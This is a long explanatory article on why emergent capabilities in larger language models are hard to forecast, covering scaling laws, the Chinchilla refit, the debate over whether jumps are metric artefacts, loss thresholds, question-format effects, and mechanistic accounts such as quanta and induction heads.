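# Why New Capabilities in Larger AI Models Are Hard to Forecast, and Whether Long-Context Retention and Fine-Tuning on Hard Reasoning Could Unlock More

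## What is an emergent capability, and what do scaling laws predict?

An emergent capability is an ability that larger language models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The term became common in machine learning in 2022, after researchers noticed that performance on some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Over the same range, the models' average error at predicting text fell along a smooth curve. Researchers call the short formula that describes such a curve a scaling law.

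### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible continuation. The text is split into tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The parameters start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to make the right output more likely. No programmer enters facts or rules of grammar by hand, as the Georgetown University research group CSET stresses in an explainer on emergence, so developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion.

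Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives unlabelled text and, at each position, predicts the next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always assigned it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. The loss cannot reach zero on real text because a sentence usually has more than one possible continuation.

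Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Developers train the pretrained model further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing an input with a good output. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones, for example from a human rater or an automatic check of the answer. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The classic scaling laws cover only pretraining.

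### The loss law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

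L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is partly random. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. When a big model is trained on little text, the extra loss comes mostly from B/D^β, so adding parameters will not reduce it much. The reverse is true for a small model trained on a lot of text.

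The constants that Hoffmann's team published were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. Hoffmann's team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of typical size.

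| Constant | Original fit (2022, unrounded) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants imply that the best model for a given compute budget is trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used.

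They tested their advice by building a model. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The new one, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, for roughly the same compute. With the corrected constants, the law gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
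| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| B/D^β | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurts it slightly, but its additional training text helps it more. (The original constants also favour it, 1.921 to 1.967.) The predicted gap of 0.026 corresponds to a rise from 13.5% to 13.9% in the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula does not predict how large an improvement in exam score to expect.

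Loss also falls slowly as models grow. With α at about 0.35, halving the size term takes roughly seven times as many parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, makes the same point about small exponents and cautions that slopes can differ between experimental regimes, so the law is a local description of the data, not a universal theorem.

It is still unclear how far the law holds beyond the training runs used to fit it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, report that Hoffmann's formula is still the most popular form but show that its constants can be hard to determine. For each of four published sets of training runs, they searched for constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in the set, the most and least optimistic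 fits disagreed about the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, and part comes from the data, which do not single out one set of constants.

Other researchers have changed the formula. Hoffmann's version adds the effects of model size and data separately, while *Skaling* (2026) lets the two interact and had lower extrapolation error in most of its tests. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that a law with an interaction better predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit. Loss forecasts are therefore good when they extrapolate modestly from careful experiments, and become less reliable as they extrapolate further.

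Parameter counts alone are now a poor guide to scale, though they worked tolerably well for the models in the 2022 debate. Developers now deliberately train small models on more tokens per parameter than is optimal for training, because small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a version of Llama 3, from Meta, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter. By the six-times rule, training this model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than training Gopher, which has 35 times as many parameters.

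### The emergent abilities of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases from earlier work and gave the field its usual definition. It calls an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones don't. It adds that scores on such an ability stay near random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then climb well above it.

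Arithmetic is the most cited example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports arithmetic scores for eight model sizes. The researchers used few-shot prompting, which meant putting some solved sums in the input before a new one, with no further training.

| Correct answers | Smallest model | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
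| Two-digit addition | 2.0% | 8.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 0.15% | 0.75% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 80.4% |

Anyone extrapolating from the three-digit scores of models with up to 6.7 billion parameters would have predicted continued failure. But the largest model is thirteen times the size of the next largest, so the scores cannot show whether the ability emerged suddenly or gradually. The threshold is also partly a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues date the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction to the 13-billion-parameter model, which got about one addition in twelve right.

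A second well-known case is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than chance when the prompt included one solved example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a Google model of the same general kind as GPT-3, later beat chance without that change. It was still near chance at 62 billion parameters but clearly above it at 540 billion, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

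A threshold such as "three-digit addition emerges at 13 billion parameters" describes one family of models in 2020 and isn't a fixed property of the ability. Wei's team pointed this out. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while the 62-billion version of PaLM did better than chance with less compute. Better data may explain the difference, or details such as splitting numbers into single digits, but nobody ran the costly experiments needed to find out.

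### Why a smooth total can hide a jump

A few months before Wei's paper, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models combine a predictable overall loss with specific abilities that no one can predict. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day.

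A model could go from very poor to nearly perfect at arithmetic with no visible change in its loss curve, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and any one task is a tiny part of it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one token in every 100,000 is a digit in the answer to an arithmetic problem, and that a larger model gives those digits a probability of 99% where its predecessor gave them 1%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.6. Averaged over all the text, it falls by 0.000046, which is more than five hundred times smaller than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

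Even on a single question, the loss can fall smoothly while the answers change qualitatively. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a test that asked models of increasing size to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave almost no probability to the correct names. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and only even larger ones got both right, although the loss on the correct answer had improved steadily with size.

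Ganguli's argument shows that a model's loss can fall smoothly with scale while specific abilities appear abruptly. It does not explain why a given ability appears when it does, as the paper acknowledges. The paper focuses more on the consequences. Predictable loss makes a larger model a safer investment because the developer knows it will be better in general. But the developer cannot list in advance what the model will be able to do, including anything harmful.

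### What "unpredictable" can mean

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to how machine-learning researchers use the word "emergence". They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence requires a new and simpler description of how a system works, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of single molecules. By this definition, emergence need not involve a sudden change, and a jump on a benchmark (a standard test) does not qualify on its own. They also ask what "cannot be predicted" means. The question is fair because the phrase covers at least three different situations.

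Sometimes "emergent" means that the change is sudden. The score stays flat as models grow and then rises steeply, so extrapolating from the flat part misses the rise. A sudden change can still be forecast, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Critics dispute emergence in this sense when they argue that the jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring.

A capability can be unpredictable in the sense that nobody knows how large an improvement will be or at what scale it will come, even when the improvement is gradual. This was true of Word in Context. The test was already known, but GPT-3's developers still misjudged what would solve it. A smoother metric helps with this kind of unpredictability only if someone can work out beforehand how it relates to the result that matters.

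Sometimes people miss a capability because nobody has thought to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got it to talk about any subject, so a product built for one purpose kept most of GPT-3's other abilities. Quanta Magazine describes a test in which models had to name a film from a row of emojis. The simplest models produced nonsense, middling ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one answered *Finding Nemo*. Nobody could have used a scaling law to forecast these results before someone wrote the question, because there were no scores to extrapolate.

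### Between models, within a run and after pretraining

Most of the 2022 evidence comes from comparing finished models of different sizes. Each model is the product of a separate training run, and models from different developers also differ in data and design.

Abilities can also appear abruptly within one training run, as the amount of training increases but the model's size stays the same. Researchers first described this in networks that learn small algorithmic tasks, and named it grokking. A developer who saves copies of the model during training can test them to see roughly when the change happened, which takes much less compute than training a series of models of different sizes.

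Some abilities appear only after SFT or RL, and Wei and colleagues counted some of these as emergent. In one early experiment, fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 68 billion. Other researchers soon got a similar benefit at 11 billion with a different architecture. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) extends the term to reasoning models, which developers train further with RL and which do extra computation before they answer. The pretraining loss law is of little use for predicting such abilities, because two models with the same predicted loss can go through very different further training. That training can matter a lot. In an early example, human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained with fine-tuning and RL on human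 feedback, to much larger models.

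## Do sudden jumps come from the way ability is measured?

The arithmetic scores in the 2022 debate counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. A model that got two digits out of three scored the same as one that produced gibberish. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this kind of scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

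### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that the answer is k tokens long. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^k. For an answer of 30 tokens this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Probability that all 30 are right |
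|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 74% |

When p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the model makes about three fewer mistakes per answer, but its score rises from 4% to 74%. The score, p^k, equals e^(−k × loss), so the answer's length, k, multiplies any change in loss. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters. If so, the score for a long answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply when model size is plotted on the usual logarithmic scale. They acknowledge that real mistakes are not independent and use the formula only for the general shape of the curve.

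Small test sets make the jump look sharper. The model in the top row is right about once in 800 attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it has an 88% chance of scoring zero. A reader would conclude that it lacks the ability entirely. If the developer has also trained only a few large models, it may have no scores from the steep part of the curve.

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold, since the answer may be a single token. The score on a question jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than every wrong one. The Brier score, where lower is better, changes continuously instead. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

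### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer's team tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples. When the team scored whole answers, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually with size. The team also generated enough extra test questions to show that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k implies.

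This is good evidence about arithmetic, because the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. But edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 38, it scores 37 and 98 as equally wrong, because each has one wrong digit. The smooth curve shows that larger models get more digits right, but how they get them could also be changing.

For other model families, the team mostly had to rely on published results. Of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed signs of emergence for any combination of task and model family. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, over 92% of the BIG-Bench cases came from two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That percentage would be more informative if we knew how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. The team could test Google's LaMDA directly because its outputs were public. On tasks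 where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

Some sudden jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and results for about ten model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations, and a few could show a jump through noise alone.

In its last test, the team deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that vision researchers do not use such harsh metrics. In small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When the researchers instead measured the share of photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten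 characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

The image experiments prove that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, but showing that one produced a particular jump in a language model requires rescoring the model's answers, as was done for arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported abilities were mirages, not that language models can't have emergent abilities.

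### From log probability to accuracy

If harsh metrics were the whole problem, a continuous metric would make benchmark scores easy to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that it does not. They broke the scoring of a multiple-choice question into four steps:

1. Take the log probability the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written.
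2. Convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide it by the total probability of all the choices offered, which gives a relative probability.
4. Score the question 1 if the right choice has the highest relative probability, and 0 otherwise. The average over all questions is the accuracy.

For each question, they measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. They did this for five families, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 did not change rank correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. The share fell to 40% at step 3 and further at step 4. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

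The damage begins at step 3 because that is where the wrong choices come in. Here is a made-up question with four options and three models of increasing size:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right choice | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Probabilities of the wrong choices | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Relative probability of the right choice | 40% | 33% | 50% |
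| Score on the question | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The probability of the right choice doubles at each size. But the medium model gives a higher probability to one wrong choice, so it gets the question wrong. No one could have predicted this from the top row alone. The Brier score also gets worse, even though it is continuous. On the real benchmarks, switching from relative probability to the Brier score barely changed the correlations.

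Shifts in probability among the wrong choices don't necessarily cancel out over thousands of questions, because a shift changes the score only if one of those choices is close to being more probable than the right one. Knowing the average probability of the wrong choices therefore doesn't help much. The researchers found that right and wrong choices tend to become more probable together as compute increases, but that for a given probability on the right choice, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong choice on each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately enough.

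So the 2023 paper was too optimistic in treating continuous metrics as predictable. But the later study measured correlations across finished models and did not make forecasts. The fall from 90% to 40% shows where information about scale is lost, but not how wrong a forecast of the average score would be.

### Users need whole answers

Wei replied to the mirage argument in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei argues that a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that giving partial credit for 37 seems unhelpful and arbitrary. On this view, exact match is often the right metric because it measures what people want from the model.

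The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts much of the mirage argument but reaches a similar conclusion in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023). He compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jump height increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply. Some real tasks are like the hurdle. In a long chain of reasoning, one wrong step can ruin everything after it, so the task itself requires every step to be right.

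The formula p^k supports this reply as much as it supports the original criticism. To succeed half the time on a task of 30 independent steps, a model needs to get each step right 97.7% of the time. For 300 steps, it needs 99.8%. A model at 97.7% would finish the longer task only about once in a thousand attempts, and users would be right to say it can't do the task. A small improvement per step, to 99.8%, would make the model useful for that task. Schaeffer and colleagues can therefore be right that nothing abrupt happened inside the model, even though the practical threshold is real.

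### Thresholds under continuous metrics

Wei also disputes that changing the metric always removes the jumps. On a BIG-Bench task where models transcribe words into the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss on the right answer has a sharp bend that is hard to predict. On some other tasks, metrics that give partial credit rise steeply at the same model size as exact match.

More systematic evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted each copy's scores on twelve benchmarks against its loss, and found that copies with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of model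 size.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), GSM8K (school maths word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb. Du's team therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

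To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. The threshold remained. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but a model can improve that much without knowing the subject. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets a better score of 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability. Du and colleagues suspect that the 2023 LaMDA analysis overlooked this, and that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four rescored tasks, though they had to infer how the scores had been normalised.

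They also object to judging a model by the probability of the right answer alone. Earlier researchers had found that right and wrong options both become more probable during most of training, and their probabilities diverge only near the end. For example, a model might learn that a question about a capital calls for the name of a city, which would make every option more probable without helping it choose between them. In the 2024 study, the log probability of the right answer tracked compute best, perhaps partly because it doesn't test whether the model can tell right from wrong.

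Other studies support this. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, under both continuous and discontinuous metrics. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked a model's grasp of grammar using pairs of sentences, one correct and one not. Its continuous metric was the log probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. For most grammatical rules, this margin grew during the same part of training as accuracy did, while the overall training loss fell smoothly throughout.

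Du's result is narrower than the new definition suggests. The team applied continuous metrics only to the two exams, so p^k could still explain the delay on the maths problems, where a model has to produce a whole solution. They trained each of the three models only once, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the seed, the random starting point of training, can determine whether a small model ever learns a task. Nobody could have calculated the figure of 2.2 beforehand. It also depends on the training text and on how the developers split that text into tokens, so it cannot be compared with, for instance, the loss of 1.97 that Hoffmann's law gives for Chinchilla.

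### Unfamiliar question formats

Scores can also stay flat at chance because of the form of the question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers suspected that newer models had seen more material resembling the tests, so they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests.

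With practice, many older models that had been guessing made double-digit gains. As practice increased, the jump gradually disappeared, and scores began to rise with compute at much smaller model sizes. Practice had this effect even on MMLU, where changing the metric had not been enough. Some models that scored at chance seem to have had much of the relevant knowledge but could not express it by picking a lettered option.

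*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes something similar within one training run. The researchers tested the model on the same set of facts in several formats. It became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at a negated version of those questions after 868,000. A tester who used only the negated version would have concluded that the model learned the facts much later than it did.

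The multiple-choice format can't fully explain Du's threshold, however. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions, and Du's models improved on it from the beginning. Du and colleagues think MMLU scores stayed flat for longer because the test is harder. RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge of many subjects.

Averaging easy and hard questions together can also hide progress within a single benchmark. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) sorted questions by difficulty. As scale increased, performance on hard questions got worse before it got better, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and then improved steadily. At first the two trends offset each other, so the average stayed flat.

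*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed jump remains when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic does not remain under a different metric. The jump in MMLU does, but practice with similar questions largely removes it. MMLU is therefore weak evidence that models gain knowledge suddenly, but fairly good evidence that they can become able to use their knowledge quite suddenly.

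### When a smooth metric helps a forecaster

Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the result they care about. In the 2022 work, small models' loss on the right answer improved while their accuracy was still at chance, so they were making progress that accuracy did not show. But Wei points out that no one could predict from the loss when accuracy would start to rise.

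To use such a signal, a forecaster has to extrapolate the smooth metric to a larger model and then convert it into a success rate. The conversion can magnify small errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a future model will get each token right between 97% and 99% of the time. By the p^k formula, its success rate would be between 40% and 74% on 30-token answers, and between 0.01% and 5% on 300-token answers, a range that spans a factor of more than 400.

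Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case, because anyone can count the digits in a sum. As Barak notes, we may not know how to break a complex task into simpler predictable parts, especially before we have solved it. There may be several valid solutions of different lengths, and a model may recover from some mistakes but not others. In such cases k has no clear value, and we couldn't predict the success rate even with a perfect forecast of loss.

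For many tasks, the only way to find the link between loss and accuracy is to measure it on existing models. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) does this for 24 tasks from Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments in which models predict what human participants did. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve from the loss on the correct answer to accuracy. The curve explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy on 15 tasks. It did not reach even that modest level on the other nine, although the researchers had designed their tasks and prompts so that loss would generally predict accuracy. Other researchers have fitted laws that predict success on maths problems from the probability a model gives to a reference solution, but such a fit needs some models that already succeed at least occasionally.

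## What happens inside a model when a capability appears?

A curve fitted from loss to accuracy can show the loss at which an ability tends to appear, but not why. Researchers have looked for explanations in simple mathematical models of learning and, more recently, inside trained networks. Much of this work suggests that models learn at least some skills abruptly, and that the overall loss is smooth because it averages over a great many skills.

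### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) assumes that predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some quanta help with far more tokens than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The final assumption is that usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

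Suppose each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens it helps with. A model that has learned the first n quanta still has extra loss on the tokens that need any of the others. Their total share is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, so many separate jumps add up to a power law. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the extra loss has the same form as the size term in Hoffmann's law, A/N^α.

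The theory also predicts how loss falls with more data. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, rare quanta require more text, and the exponent for data should be α/(α+1), where α is the exponent for model size. The corrected fit of Hoffmann's law provides a rough check. Its exponent for model size is 0.348, so the exponent for data should be 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps. The theory therefore explains the curve's power-law shape better than its steepness.

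To show that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfies their assumptions. Each input had 100 random bits and a label indicating which of 500 subtasks to do. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, so a network can't partly solve a subtask. The most common subtask made up about a third of the data, the 100th most common about one example in 1,800, and the rarest about one in 17,000.

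Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell as a power law. When a network learned the 100th subtask, it went from guessing to being right nearly every time on that subtask, but its average loss fell by only about 0.05% of the starting value.

The results on real text were less tidy. The team measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of models of many sizes that EleutherAI trained on the same 300 billion tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta help to predict the same token. That explanation is hard to refute, because any smooth curve can be described as the sum of enough small steps. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some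 of the sharp drops might be due to chance, since they did not compare several random seeds at each size.

They also looked for quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated how small changes to each parameter would affect the loss, and grouped tokens with similar effects. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continued a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08, and the measured exponent was −1.24. The team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strict test of it.

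If the theory is right, a forecaster could estimate when a skill will appear from how often that skill would help a model predict the training text. This would be difficult for skills nobody has thought of and for tasks that need several skills at once.

### Tasks that need several skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) treats competence at a skill as a matter of degree, defined as the share of questions a model gets right about texts that require the skill. In this theory, each piece of text requires several skills, drawn at random from a long list. For instance, to understand a sentence about a council refusing protesters a permit "because they feared violence", a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the word "because" and know something about councils and protests.

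Arora and Goyal take the scaling law for loss as given and calculate how competent a model must be at a given loss, even if its mistakes fall in the least favourable places. If scaling up divides the extra loss by k, the competence they could guarantee for single skills before scaling up then holds for combinations of k skills. Suppose the extra loss halves with ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, which together require a hundred times the compute. Pairs of skills then lag behind single skills by a factor of ten in both parameters and tokens, groups of four by 100 and groups of eight by 1,000.

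A simpler calculation gives the same lag. Suppose the smallest model fails at each skill 40% of the time, and the failure rate halves with every tenfold increase in scale. Assume also that a model completes a task only if it succeeds at every skill the task needs, and that failures at different skills are independent.

| Scale | One skill | Two skills | Four skills | Eight skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
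| 1 | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| 10 | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 100 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The success rate passes 80% at a scale of 10 for one skill, 100 for two, 1,000 for four and 10,000 for eight. The smallest model appears unable to do the eight-skill task, even though it has each skill more often than not. The arithmetic is the same as for exact match, with skills in place of tokens.

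Arora and Goyal stress how short the lag is between learning single skills and learning to combine them. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10^32 ways to pick eight in order, far more than any training text could contain. They calculate that if a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, a larger model trained on 10 trillion would be good at most groups of eight, though it would have seen almost none of those groups in training. The actual lag could be even shorter, because they calculate only the minimum improvement. But the guarantee applies only to text like the training data, and it assumes that a model's mistakes on questions about a text closely track its extra loss.

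Experiments with image generators provide some support. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small models to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The models saw only some of the eight combinations during training. They learned to draw unseen combinations later than familiar ones, and learned last those that differed from every training example in two properties. The ability to draw unseen combinations also appeared suddenly, partly because of how the pictures were scored. Each picture's score was the product of three probabilities, one for each property, so a single low probability made the whole score low, much as a single error makes an answer wrong under exact match.

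### Attention heads

These theories don't specify what a skill is inside a network. For a few simple skills, researchers have found the responsible components, many of which are attention heads.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that represents the token there and what the model has computed about it. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives the current token and each earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current position. These weights are the head's attention pattern, which is sparse if nearly all the weight is on a few tokens. The one-billion-parameter version of Pythia has 16 layers with 8 heads each.

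During training, a model has to learn which earlier tokens matter for each prediction. An attention head that weights a thousand tokens equally gives the one that matters only a thousandth of the total weight.

Induction heads are the best-known example of a useful pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Maria Kowalski" and, a page later, the name "Maria" comes up again. An induction head helps the model to predict "Kowalski", even if the name never appeared in training. This takes two heads in different layers:

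1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Kowalski" records that "Maria" came just before it.
2. When the model reaches the second "Maria", the induction head finds the position whose preceding token was also "Maria", and copies the token there as the prediction.

The ability needs both steps, which may be part of why it appears suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues. In the models they studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve had a small bump.

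Olsson's team also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. They changed the attention calculation so that it automatically included information about the preceding token, which removed the need for the first head. Single-layer models, which otherwise never learn this skill, now learned it, and deeper models learned it earlier. This is stronger evidence of causation than timing alone.

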